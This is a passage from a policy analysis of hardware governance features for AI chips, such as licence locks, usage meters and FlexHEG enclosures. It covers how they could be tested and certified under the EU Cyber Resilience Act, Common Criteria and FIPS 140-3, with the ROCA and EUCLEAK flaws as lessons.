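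A tamper-evident enclosure may be enough to verify past use if inspectors can visit. It can't prevent future misuse, because an owner who no longer cares about getting caught can break in. To prevent that misuse, Petrie and Aarne want the enclosure to detect the break-in and permanently disable the chip. A false alarm would then destroy a working chip. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, even a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm per chip per day would destroy one about every 100 days.

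### What exists today

None of these features is ready to certify as a defence against a determined owner, although some of the parts are already on sale.

| Feature | What exists | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Licence lock in firmware | Signed firmware and rollback protection on the H100; similar commercial licences from Intel | Petrie estimated six months to develop a robust version |
| Licence lock in circuits | A paper design | Ansari: requires research and development |
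| Usage meter on the chip | Counters on the H100, but no working tamper-resistant meter | Ansari: requires research and development |
| FlexHEG | A prototype that measures power use | Ansari: requires research and development; Scher and Thiergart: one version could take less than two years to design and test |

Ansari uses the label "requires research and development" for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. The FlexHEG prototype is only a partial exception, because it takes detailed power readings that could help check other measurements but is not the complete guarantee processor and enclosure.

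Intel On Demand, which sells licences that unlock extra functions on Intel processors, is the closest commercial equivalent to a licence lock. It shows that a manufacturer can run such a system, but it is weak evidence about security, because people would have more reason to attack a lock on AI chips. The owner of thousands of smuggled chips could gain the use of an entire data centre by defeating the lock, while an Intel customer would save only the price of a licence.

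The estimates differ so much partly because they assume different levels of security. Petrie estimated how long it would take to write the firmware, and accepted that expensive physical attacks might defeat it. Ansari rates licensing as "near-term" if it builds on commercial security features, but says it needs research if it has to withstand a state with physical access to the chips.

Petrie and Aarne estimated that chips with a built-in guarantee processor would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development, counted from when a manufacturer starts work. They hoped to speed this up by fitting the processor to existing machines, and aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027. Ansari's April 2026 rating makes that date look unrealistic.

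### What an assessor could test

The claim that "the licence lock works" is too vague to test. An assessor would have to break it into narrower claims, and do the same for usage meters and FlexHEG.

| Claim | Applies to | Possible test | Is there a standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip refuses expired, altered or copied licences | Licence lock | Load bad licences and see whether the chip runs | None for AI chips, but the test is simple |
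| Nobody can reset the counter | Licence lock, usage meter, FlexHEG | Cut the power, restore old memory, disturb the voltage | Partly: standards for security devices cover protected memory |
| The chip stops or slows at zero | Licence lock | Use up the allowance, then look for circuits the lock does not control | None |
| The count misses no work | Usage meter, FlexHEG | Run programs of known size, including some written to avoid the meter | None |
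| Opening the enclosure leaves a trace or disables the chip | FlexHEG | Try to open it undetected | Partly: FIPS 140-3 |
| The feature reports nothing else | Licence lock, usage meter, FlexHEG | Record what the chip sends and examine its design | None, and no test could fully prove it |

The claim that a chip refuses invalid licences is the easiest to check. An engineer could try a licence issued for another chip, one altered to grant a larger allowance, and one the chip has already used. The chip should reject all three. This would show that the firmware follows the rules under normal conditions, but an attacker could briefly change the voltage at the right moment and make an unprotected chip accept an invalid signature. Testing a chip's resistance to such attacks requires a specialised laboratory.

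Letting a chip's allowance run out also isn't enough for an assessor to confirm that the chip stops, because some circuits might still work and an owner could write software that uses only those. Petrie (2025) recommends auditing the chip's layout to ensure that every data path passes through several security blocks. The manufacturer would have to hand over the complete design, and the assessor would need people who could understand it.

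FIPS 140-3, an American standard for cryptographic devices, is the nearest existing model for testing the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar process for the guarantee processor. As of April 2025, only four devices held the highest rating for physical protection, all sold by IBM or Private Machines. An enclosure for an AI chip would also have to let out a lot of heat. A FIPS certificate would be evidence that the enclosure protects its contents, but not that the meter inside counts correctly.

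It is harder to test whether the meter misses any work, because nobody has agreed what it should count. O'Gara and colleagues list several candidates, including floating-point operations, integer operations and data transfers to memory. A meter that counted only floating-point operations would miss the work of a model that ran on integers. Legislators would also have to decide whether an 8-bit floating-point operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, and set a permitted error, as the law does for electricity meters.

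If the EU required only that every AI chip have "a reliable usage meter", two notified bodies could approve meters that gave very different totals for the same training run. They would have nothing definite to assess the meters against without an agreed requirement and a standard for testing it.

### The H20 dispute

Governments want to know whether an owner can defeat a governance feature, but buyers may worry more that the chip contains something the manufacturer has not told them about.

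On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors (hidden ways to access or control a device) in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia sold in China. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting evidence, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). In its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking on exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

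A proposal to add tracking is not evidence that the H20 already had it, but the dispute seems to have had commercial consequences. Over the following weeks, Chinese authorities discouraged local companies from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

Nvidia denied the allegation in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, writing that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The claim that GPUs should not have kill switches is a problem for licence locks. A licence lock is not a backdoor if the manufacturer discloses it, but it still gives someone else the power to stop the owner's chip. A usage meter need not give anyone that power.

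No test of a chip could reassure a buyer that a regulator will keep renewing its licence, so the rules for signing licences matter more. If three governments all had to sign, none could secretly issue a licence alone, but each could stop the chips by refusing. If any two of the three signatures were enough, no single government could issue a licence or stop the chips.

### Can anyone prove that a hidden function is absent?

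Ordinary testing could find a backdoor but couldn't rule one out. A malicious designer could make a chip behave normally until it received a secret 128-bit number. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 such numbers, so an assessor who tried a billion per second would need about 10^22 years to try them all.

Monitoring what a chip sends out has similar limits. If a chip has an offline licence lock, its owner can keep it disconnected from the internet and pass licences to it by hand, so it has little opportunity to leak anything. But a usage meter has to send signed reports. Some common signature methods include a random number, which a malicious chip could replace with a few bytes of stolen data. The report would still look normal and its signature would be valid.

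Assessors can learn more from the design itself. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Random sampling could miss a change made to only a few chips. Detailed imaging also requires taking the chip apart, so the chips examined most closely never reach the buyer.

A small guarantee processor is much easier to examine than a GPU with 80 billion transistors and a secret design. But a buyer who fears a backdoor will worry about the GPU too, and a certificate for the guarantee processor would not cover the GPU. The certificate would not cover later firmware either, so under the FlexHEG proposal the guarantee processor would reject any update that a specified group of stakeholders had not approved.

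Experts may miss a deliberate weakness even in a published design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite the suspicion that the US National Security Agency inserted subtle flaws into two American cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They think physical defences would be even harder to check, because the science behind them is less mature. They would prefer rival countries to design the system together and justify each choice to one another, so that an odd choice would stand out before anyone built the chip.

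An outside assessor could certify that it had examined a particular design and firmware version, compared them with a sample of chips and found no hidden function. That would be useful evidence, especially against crude backdoors, but it would fall well short of proving that no hidden function exists.

### Whose assessor would each side accept?

American officials would be unlikely to trust a Chinese laboratory to decide whether Chinese owners could defeat a licence lock. Chinese officials would have equally good reason to doubt an American laboratory that found no backdoor. They might doubt even a European notified body, because EU governments appoint these bodies and many of those governments are military allies of the United States. The Chinese government would also have no right to see the test results.

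Aarne and Petrie propose designs that would reduce the need for a shared assessor. Two rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. Each bloc would then need to trust only its own processor's reports. But either bloc could stop the chips by making its processor give a different output, and both would still have to trust the enclosure around the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc.

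A notified body's certificate could still be useful to buyers in countries that are less suspicious of Europe. These buyers would want to see the reasoning behind the certificate, but the regulator would want to keep details of the defences from attackers. IBM and Private Machines publish little about how their most secure devices resist tampering. A regulator might welcome that secrecy, but a buyer who suspects a backdoor would have one more reason to refuse the chip.

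## Self-declaration or third party: where the Cyber Resilience Act would put an AI chip

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires security checks before sale on hardware and software that connects to another device or a network, including components sold separately. This includes AI chips supplied in the EU, except those made exclusively for defence or national security. The Act has no rules on location verification, usage metering or licence locks. But it covers the security features they depend on, such as key storage and signed firmware, and determines whether a notified body has to examine those features or the manufacturer can declare that they comply.

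### The Act's four tiers

Most products belong to a default tier, and manufacturers can assess these products themselves. The rules are stricter for products whose security flaws could do widespread damage. Annex III lists "important" products in two classes, and Annex IV lists "critical" ones.

| Tier | Examples | How the manufacturer can show conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Anything the annexes do not list | Self-declaration (module A), or a stricter route if it prefers |
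| Important, class I | Password managers, operating systems, routers | Self-declaration, but only if it fully applies a harmonised standard or an accepted substitute; otherwise modules B and C, or module H |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, tamper-resistant microprocessors | Modules B and C, module H, or an EU cybersecurity certificate |
| Critical | Smartcards, payment terminals, tachographs | An EU cybersecurity certificate if the Commission makes one compulsory; otherwise the class II routes |

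Oddly, the class I rule reduces outside scrutiny once a standard exists. Until then, the manufacturer has to go to a notified body or obtain an EU certificate under a scheme such as EUCC. Afterwards, it can follow the standard and sign its own declaration.

The Act does not offer modules D or F, so after a type examination no notified body has to audit the production line or test the finished chips. Under module H a notified body would audit production, but the manufacturer chooses the route. Type examination under the Act does, however, cover how the manufacturer finds and fixes vulnerabilities as well as the design, which matters for any feature that people will keep attacking after sale.

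### Which tier fits an AI chip?

The annexes do little more than name the categories. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) describes each one, and has been in force since 21 December 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. A product belongs to a category if it has that category's "core functionality", even if it also has other functions, as an operating system with a calculator does. Containing a product from a category is not enough, so a news app with a built-in web browser does not count as a browser, or a smartphone with a password manager as a password manager.

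Whether a third party must assess an AI chip depends partly on whether the manufacturer sells the chip itself or a server containing it. AI chips often reach data centres inside finished servers. If a company outside the EU buys the chips, builds them into a server and ships it to Germany, the product on the EU market is probably the server. The annexes have no category for running whatever programs the owner chooses, so the server would fall into the default tier even if the chips inside it would be class I on their own. The server's manufacturer would have to take care that the chips did not make it insecure, but could declare this itself, without a third-party assessment.

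Two class I entries could cover a chip sold separately. The first is for microprocessors with security functions, which the Commission describes as circuits that carry out "central processing functions". A GPU fits this entry poorly because it usually takes its instructions from a separate central processor. A chip that combined a GPU and a central processor would fit better.

The other entry covers application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) with security functions. An ASIC is a chip designed, at least in part, for a specific function or application. An accelerator that only runs neural networks is a clear example. A GPU is harder to place, because it can also render graphics or simulate the weather.

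Both entries require security functions meant to protect other products, networks or services "beyond" the chip. Attestation probably qualifies, since a customer who rents a chip can use attestation to decide whether to trust the cloud service. A licence lock probably doesn't, because it restricts the chip and protects nothing beyond it. Adding a licence lock to a chip that already has attestation would therefore not change the chip's classification.

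A manufacturer could still argue that a GPU belongs in the default tier because nobody buys one mainly for its security functions. However, the ASIC entry describes security functions as an addition to the chip's main job, so they needn't be the main reason for buying it. Class I therefore seems likely for a purpose-built accelerator, while a GPU could fall into either tier.

Making a chip harder to tamper with might not change its tier either. Class II includes tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers, but not tamper-resistant ASICs. Those entries also cover only products designed for level 2 or 3 of AVA_VAN, a Common Criteria scale based on how capable an attacker the product should withstand. A manufacturer that aimed for a lower level, or for none, would stay in class I. This is a bad incentive for a governance feature, because a company can improve its chance of avoiding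 an outside examination by promising less protection.

FlexHEG, the proposal to seal an AI chip and a guarantee processor in one enclosure, might count as a critical product. Annex IV includes "hardware devices with security boxes", which handle sensitive data or cryptography inside a physical envelope that reveals, resists or responds to tampering. A FlexHEG unit does all of this. Its manufacturer could reply that the unit's core function is AI computation and the envelope is secondary. That argument would be weaker for a guarantee processor sold separately. If its designers aimed for AVA_VAN level 4 or above, the processor would closely match the description of a "secure element", another critical product.

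| Product on the EU market | Likely tier | Could the manufacturer self-declare? |
|---|---|---|
| Server that contains AI chips | Default | Yes |
| GPU with attestation | Default or class I | Yes if default; only with a full standard or accepted substitute if class I |
| Purpose-built AI accelerator with attestation | Class I | Only with a full standard or accepted substitute |
| Combined central processor and GPU, designed for AVA_VAN level 2 or 3 | Class II, if it counts as a microprocessor | No |
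| FlexHEG unit | Critical, or lower if AI computation is its core function | No if critical |
| Separate guarantee processor, designed for AVA_VAN level 4 or above | Critical | No |

The Act also treats remote data processing as part of the product if the manufacturer is responsible for the software and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. Nvidia's verification service might qualify if attestation counts as a function of the chip. Landmark servers run by an independent operator would not qualify, because the Act excludes cloud services designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. Using an independent operator would remove the conflict of interest that worried CSET, but it would also exclude those servers from the assessment.

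### Who is ready to do the assessments?

The Act takes effect in stages:

- From 11 June 2026, member states could designate notified bodies for it.
- From 11 September 2026, manufacturers had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents.
- By 11 December 2026, member states are supposed to try to have enough notified bodies in place.
- From 11 December 2027, the remaining rules apply.

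According to the law firm K&L Gates' *Cyber Resilience Act Part One* (2026), most of the Act will cover only products placed on the market from the last of these dates. Chips already in data centres by then will not need a new assessment.

As of 8 September 2026, NANDO, the Commission's list of notified bodies, had none for the Cyber Resilience Act, according to *On 11 June 2026, the CRA's Rules on Notified Bodies* (2026) from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. The guide also reported that designating each body takes months. This casts doubt on the expectation of European Accreditation, which brings together national accreditation bodies, that enough notified bodies would be operational before December 2026.

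New bodies also need suitable staff. *Technical Competence Requirements*, published in June 2026 by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, includes knowledge of the client's products, processes and business sector among the skills assessors should have.

Standards are only slightly further along. The first, published on 18 November 2026, sets general principles for managing cybersecurity from design to the end of support, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. More than 30 are in preparation, and the planned scope includes microprocessors and microcontrollers. The announcement does not mention a citation in the Official Journal, so manufacturers may not yet be able to rely on the first standard for a presumption of conformity.

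A manufacturer that wants to launch a class I accelerator in January 2028 will need a notified body if no cited standard or accepted substitute covers the product. If no notified body is qualified to assess AI chips, the manufacturer can't legally sell the accelerator in the EU. Finland's cybersecurity authority, NCSC-FI, has warned that too little assessment capacity could affect which products reach the market. Governments that also wanted governance features assessed would be competing for the same few experts.

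### A law that protects the owner

The Act protects users from outsiders who might attack their products. A governance feature restricts the user on a regulator's behalf, so the person attacking it may be the user.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns of an "actively exploited vulnerability" must send an early warning to ENISA and a national response team within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. But a vulnerability meets this definition only if a malicious actor has exploited it "without permission of the system owner". A company that breaks the licence lock on its own chips has the owner's permission, so the manufacturer would have no duty to report the break as an actively exploited vulnerability.

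The manufacturer must also report severe incidents, including those that weaken a product's ability to protect important functions. A regulator could argue that a broken licence lock qualifies, but the manufacturer could answer that the lock was never important to the user. A new duty to report such attacks would be more reliable than a broad reading of this one.

The Act's essential requirements rest on the same assumption. A product must protect its data, programs and settings from changes "not authorised by the user". But a usage meter mainly needs protection from changes the user does authorise, so a chip could meet this requirement and still let its owner reset the meter.

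Other requirements could give the owner a way out of a governance feature:

- A product must record relevant security activity, "with an opt-out mechanism for the user". If this applied to usage metering, the owner could switch the meter off.
- Users must be able to delete "all data and settings" permanently. Read literally, this includes the meter's running total and the licence lock's record of which licences it has used.
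- Where automatic security updates are appropriate, users must be able to opt out of them. CNAS's design depends on a chip that refuses to run old firmware.
- The product must protect the availability of its essential functions. A licence lock deliberately makes the chip unavailable, and a failure of the licence server could do the same to owners who have broken no rules.

A location check might also seem to break the rule that a product should process only the data it needs for its intended purpose. That problem is easier to solve, because the manufacturer defines the purpose and can openly include verifying the chip's location.

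The other conflicts don't look insurmountable either. The requirements apply only where they are relevant to the product's cybersecurity risks, and a manufacturer can explain in its technical file why one doesn't apply. It could argue, for example, that a usage meter does not record security activity. But one notified body might accept that argument and another reject it. A law that made governance features compulsory should therefore specify which data the owner may not delete, which functions the owner may not switch off and when a regulator may stop a chip.

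The disclosure rule would need an exception too. Once a security update is available, the manufacturer must publish information about the vulnerability it fixes, though it may wait until users have had a chance to install the update. That works for ordinary users, who will install it, but an owner who wants to escape a licence lock would learn where the flaw is and have every reason to leave the chip unpatched.

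Assessment under the Act could still provide useful evidence. A notified body that examined how a chip stores its keys, checks its firmware and receives updates would have tested parts that every governance feature needs. The Act also requires the manufacturer to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless it expects the product to be in use for less time. The regulator would need further tests that treat the owner as the attacker, including physical attacks on the chip.

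### Chips that never enter the EU

The Act applies to products supplied on the EU market, wherever the manufacturer is based. HSF Kramer gives British businesses as an example of firms that may have to comply. Nvidia will have to comply when it sells a chip to a data centre in France. But if Nvidia's chips travel from a factory in Taiwan to a distributor in Malaysia, they never enter the EU market and the Act does not apply to them. Smugglers could therefore use the route that Grunewald described, through Malaysia to China, without anyone breaking this law.

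An EU certificate could still be useful to American export officials. Manufacturers often sell one design in many countries, and a type examination in Europe would be evidence about that design everywhere. BIS could require both the certificate and the release of the evaluation report as conditions of an export licence. But someone would have to confirm that the chips bound for, say, Malaysia had the same circuits and firmware as the type the notified body examined. Otherwise the manufacturer could disable a feature for customers outside the EU without making the certificate false.

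The Act would offer a little more help if someone diverted chips from within the EU. For ten years, importers and distributors must be able to tell the authorities, on request, which company supplied them with a product and, where they have the information, which businesses in the supply chain they passed it on to. Investigators could use these records to trace a consignment from trader to trader, but the records might stop at the data centre, because a company that only uses chips is not an "economic operator".

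A single EU country could not simply add a licence lock to the cybersecurity requirements for selling chips, because member states may not block products that comply with the Act over matters it covers. They have more freedom over what they buy and over national security. They can also set extra requirements for products used by organisations covered by the EU's network security directive, including most larger cloud companies. A government could use these powers to require governance features in its own data centres, or perhaps in commercial ones, but this would not affect chips in Singapore.

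### The AI Act relies mostly on self-assessment

Conformity assessments under the EU's AI Act concern AI systems rather than the chips that run them. Even for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, most providers carry out the assessment themselves under a procedure called internal control. Notified bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and AI built into products that already need third-party assessment, such as certain medical devices.

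If a high-risk AI system is also an important or critical product under the Cyber Resilience Act, the provider can't use the AI Act's internal control procedure to avoid a stricter cybersecurity assessment.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to simplify compliance. Legislators acknowledged that standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their conformity assessment systems. They narrowed the definition of a "safety component" so that an AI system does not count as one merely because it is inside a regulated product. This should keep some systems out of the high-risk category, and so away from notified bodies. The Commission can also switch off particular AI Act requirements where product law already gives the same protection.

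These changes were meant to reduce the burden on companies, and they suggest that the EU has little interest in new third-party assessments. They also leave no one to assess usage metering. The AI Act's computation threshold of 10^25 operations applies to general-purpose models, and notified bodies have no role in checking those models or the developer's count of operations.

### Should the manufacturer assess its own chip?

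Manufacturers have a reasonable case for self-declaration, because an outside assessment costs money and small companies find it hardest to pay. The Act therefore requires lower fees for small companies, but few companies that design advanced AI chips are small.

Delay may be a bigger problem than fees. If an assessment takes six months and a manufacturer releases a new generation of chips every year, each chip would go on sale when its replacement is only six months away. A shortage of notified bodies would lengthen the wait, and the manufacturer could do little about it.

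The Act reduces this problem for updates. A security fix that lowers risk without changing the product's intended purpose is not normally a "substantial modification", so it does not trigger a new assessment. But an update that made a licence lock easier to bypass would not harm the chip's owner, so the manufacturer could describe it as a minor change. The law would have to require a new assessment for any change to the lock's security, whatever its effect on the owner.

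Manufacturers also know their designs far better than an outside assessor could. Nvidia's engineers understand why they put each circuit where they did, and they have tools and test data that a notified body would struggle to reproduce. A poor assessor might spend months reading documents and still miss a flaw that a company engineer could have pointed out in an afternoon, if the engineer were willing to. A third-party assessment doesn't prevent the manufacturer from doing its own tests first, and type examination already requires it to hand over evidence that its design works.

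The certification industry has tested household appliances to support its side of the argument. It ran the tests itself and earns its income from certificates, so it had an interest in certified products doing better. Manufacturers that choose to pay for certification may also be more careful to begin with, in which case their products would do better even without it.

Even an independent version of these tests would provide little evidence about AI chips. Appliance tests check for accidental faults, such as a live wire that a user could touch. They do not show whether an assessor can find a weakness that a skilled attacker would exploit. A better comparison would be to have the same team of attackers try to break a set of self-declared chips and a set of certified ones, with the same budget and time for each set, and count how many they broke in each.

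Customers who suffer from an insecure chip complain and may buy from a competitor next time, which gives manufacturers a reason to declare ordinary cybersecurity accurately. With a licence lock, a false declaration could win the manufacturer sales until someone outside the company tested the chip.

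## How laboratories certify security chips, and what they have missed

Laboratories already test chips for bank cards and passports by attacking them before they are sold. A thief can take a stolen card home, so its chip has to protect its secret key from someone who can open the chip, measure it and disturb its power supply. The owner of an AI chip with a licence lock would have the same access, possibly for years.

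Most of these tests follow Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) counted 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates.

### From a claim to a certificate

Common Criteria gives manufacturers a standard way to make claims about a product's security and laboratories a method for checking them, but it does not set a minimum level of security. The manufacturer writes its claims in a document called a security target, which identifies the product, the secrets it protects, the attacks it should withstand and the conditions in which people will use it.

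Manufacturers usually start from a protection profile, a shared set of claims for one type of product. If two passport chips follow the same profile, a government can compare them directly.

*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes the first three steps of a typical evaluation, and a public or authorised certification body adds the fourth:

1. The manufacturer works out what evidence its claims require.
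2. It writes the security target and sends it to a testing laboratory with the evidence.
3. The laboratory checks the evidence against the claims, runs its own tests and searches for vulnerabilities.
4. The certification body reviews the laboratory's work and decides whether to issue a certificate.

The evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7, shows how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. A higher EAL requires more evidence but does not add security features. A separate scale, AVA_VAN, rates the strength of the attacker assumed in testing, from 1 to 5.

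A certificate's usefulness depends on the assumptions in the security target. Janovsky and colleagues give the example of a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers could not connect a malicious device to the local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the camera's network connection. They also cite an older study of a version of Windows that earned EAL4 on the assumption that its users were not hostile.

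A manufacturer could write a similar assumption into the security target for a licence lock by treating the chip's owner as trustworthy. The certificate would be genuine, but a regulator would learn almost nothing from it. To prevent this, the regulator could write the protection profile itself and name the owner as an attacker.

### How a laboratory scores an attack

Someone with enough time and money can extract the secrets from almost any chip. Laboratories therefore score each attack they find by how difficult it is. For smartcards, European laboratories assign points for the time, expertise, equipment, inside knowledge and access to samples that an attack needs. They score finding the attack separately from repeating it on another chip.

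Suppose an expert needs three weeks to develop an attack and half a day to repeat it:

| Factor | What the attack needs | Points to find it | Points to repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Three weeks, then half a day | 3 | 3 |
| Expertise | An expert | 5 | 4 |
| Knowledge of the chip | Public information | 0 | 0 |
| Access | Fewer than ten chips | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| Total | | 11 | 11 |

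The attack scores 22. To pass at AVA_VAN level 5, a chip has to withstand every attack that scores less than 31, so this chip would fail.

If the attacker also needs closely guarded design documents in both phases, that adds 11 points, for a total of 33, and the same chip passes. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, Nemec, Sys and colleagues criticise certification for rewarding secrecy in this way. They argue that secrecy can delay the discovery of a flaw, so that more devices are in use by the time someone finds it.

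The score also leaves out what the attacker stands to gain. Few bank cards are worth weeks of an expert's time. But 10,000 smuggled AI chips at $30,000 each are worth $300 million, and their owner has to find the attack only once. A regulator might reasonably want a higher threshold for a licence lock than for a bank card.

### The EU scheme

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* set up EUCC, the EU's scheme for Common Criteria certificates. Its two levels are "substantial", which corresponds to AVA_VAN levels 1 and 2, and "high", which corresponds to levels 3 to 5. Laboratories and certification bodies need accreditation for either level, and for "high" they also need authorisation from a national authority.

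Under the Cyber Resilience Act, some manufacturers can use an EUCC certificate instead of going to a notified body, but the two assessments work differently.

| | Notified body | EUCC |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The body that assesses the product | A certification body, after a laboratory has tested the product |
| What the product has to meet | Requirements in a product law | Claims in a security target |
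| Strength of attacker | Only as precise as the law or standard | An AVA_VAN level |
| What the public can read | The evaluation report only if the manufacturer agrees | The security target and a certification report |
| Is it compulsory? | Yes, where a law requires it | No, unless another law requires it |

EUCC suits governance features better in two ways. The certificate specifies how strong an attacker the chip should withstand, and a regulator in another country can read what the laboratory evaluated. However, Janovsky and colleagues found that laboratories often keep their test steps, tools and results confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat their evaluations.

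### FIPS 140-3 and the limits of mutual recognition

The American counterpart, FIPS 140-3, covers only cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that stores keys and uses them to encrypt or sign. Accredited laboratories test each module against a fixed list of requirements for one of four security levels. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Canadian partner then review the results.

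Janovsky and colleagues write that getting a certificate under schemes such as Common Criteria and FIPS 140 takes months or even years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. A large chip designer could easily afford the fees, but the wait is a bigger problem for a company that releases a new chip every year.

A European certificate would not be enough for American officials. Under a 2014 arrangement, countries recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates, but generally only up to EAL2 unless the product follows an internationally agreed profile. European countries recognise higher levels among themselves for smartcards. The 2014 arrangement does not cover FIPS 140-3.

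Janovsky and colleagues list certificate formats from 17 countries, including the United States, Singapore and Malaysia. China is not among them, so recognition between laboratories would not resolve the distrust that surrounded Nvidia's H20.

### ROCA: a flaw anyone could exploit from a distance

In 2017, Nemec and colleagues reported that a software library from Infineon, a German chipmaker, produced weak keys for RSA, a common method of signing and encrypting data. An attacker could calculate the private key from the public one without touching the device.

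The researchers estimated that the flaw, known as ROCA, affected at least tens of millions of devices. Some had Common Criteria certificates at EAL5 or above, and some had certificates under FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3. Infineon had been supplying the code since at least 2012. The cr.yp.to blog (2017) quotes Infineon's response that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had certified the function, and that nobody had discovered a mathematical weakness during certification.

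Nemec and colleagues estimated that breaking one key of the common 2048-bit length would cost at most about $40,000 on rented computers and half that on average. Such estimates can quickly become outdated. The cr.yp.to blog discusses an estimate that breaking Estonia's 750,000 affected identity cards would cost €60 billion, or €80,000 each, and argues that the real cost was thousands of times lower.

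Estonians use these cards to sign documents, vote and deal with the government online. Nemec and colleagues sampled the keys of 130,152 citizens and found that 71,417, or 55%, were vulnerable. All 4,414 keys they sampled from e-residents, foreigners with an Estonian digital identity, were vulnerable too.

Estonia suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards in November 2017. A software update let people renew their cards, often from their own computers, so the country did not have to replace them all, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). The authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) reports that holders had renewed 494,000 cards, or 95% of those in electronic use, by the end of March 2018. The government revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 others. The authority knew of no case of anyone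 abusing the flaw.

This recovery depended on people wanting their cards to work. The owner of a smuggled AI chip would have no reason to renew a weak key, because the weakness would help them cheat. A regulator could revoke the key, but if the chip only had location verification, it would just join the others that had stopped giving valid replies. Revocation would work better if the chip had to prove its identity to get a new licence.

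ROCA also undermined attestation, which location checks depend on. Nemec and colleagues examined the security chips in 41 laptops and found that 10 produced vulnerable keys. Anyone who calculated such a chip's keys could forge the data it reports about itself. A similar flaw in an AI chip would let its owner fake the results of location checks without opening the chip to get its key.

Tracing the affected products was also difficult. Infineon learned of the flaw in February 2017, and an Austrian company's warning reached EU governments in June. But Janovsky and colleagues found that Estonia did not realise its cards were affected until about the start of September. The warning named two other products, and Estonia's cards used a different certified chip with the same faulty library. To avoid the same delay, a regulator of AI chips would need a list of the security components and software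 libraries in each chip model.

### EUCLEAK: about 80 evaluations and one missed flaw

Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, reported another flaw in Infineon's library, in its code for ECDSA, a different method of signing. The flaw let someone with physical access to a chip recover its secret key. Roche, of the security company NinjaLab, demonstrated this on a YubiKey, a small device used to log in to websites. He needed a few minutes of measurements with expensive equipment, then about a day of computing.

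Roche estimated that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years and gone unnoticed in about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, all at AVA_VAN level 4 or 5. He lists 77 certification reports for the affected chip families.

If each of 77 evaluations had independently had a 10% chance of catching the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it would be:

0.9^77 ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

So either the chance of catching the flaw was much lower than 10%, or the evaluations were not independent. Both are plausible, because the flaw was subtle and, as Janovsky and colleagues note, the same laboratory usually re-evaluates a product year after year. A buyer should not assume that twenty certificates for a chip family provide twenty times as much evidence as one.

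Roche advised people to keep using their YubiKeys. An attacker would have to obtain and open the device, and most people face a greater danger from fake login pages. That advice would not reassure a regulator of AI chips, because the attacker would be the chip's owner. At ten minutes per chip, an owner could measure 10,000 chips in about 70 days using one set of equipment, or in a week using ten.

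Nobody can update the library on the vast majority of chips already in use. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, replaced Infineon's code in new devices from May 2024, but owners of older ones cannot install the new version. In slides from March 2025, Roche listed 12 new certificates issued since the disclosure. He knew of no corrected library for Infineon's oldest affected chip family, which includes the chip in the YubiKey he attacked.

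The episode also shows why laboratories are still useful. Infineon offered Roche a chip with the corrected code, but he declined to check it. Without the source code, he could not easily have confirmed that Infineon had made the change it described. The evaluation laboratory has the source code and could look for flaws that an outsider would need years to find. Roche's project took about two years, with long pauses.

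### What the wider record shows

ROCA and EUCLEAK are famous because they were serious, so they don't show how often certified products fail. To study certified products as a whole, Janovsky and colleagues wrote software that matched Common Criteria certificates to the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known security flaws. They found at least one matching vulnerability for 362 of 5,356 certificates, or about 7%.

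The true figure is probably higher, because many flaws never enter the database, especially those in smartcards, whose makers rarely report them there. The researchers found only two distinct smartcard vulnerabilities, one of them ROCA, and left smartcards out of the rest of their analysis. The database is therefore least informative about the products most similar to a secure key store on an AI chip.

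Of the matched vulnerabilities, 59% became public after the product's certification. The other 41% were already public, but the manufacturer might have fixed the flaw in the certified version, or the flaw might lie in a part that the security target excluded. The software could not distinguish these cases.

Products that faced more scrutiny tended to have less severe vulnerabilities. The correlation between a product's AVA_VAN level and the average severity of its vulnerabilities was −0.34, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would mean none. The correlation with the number of vulnerabilities was only −0.08. This is modest evidence that tougher evaluations help, though companies that pay for them may also design their products more carefully.

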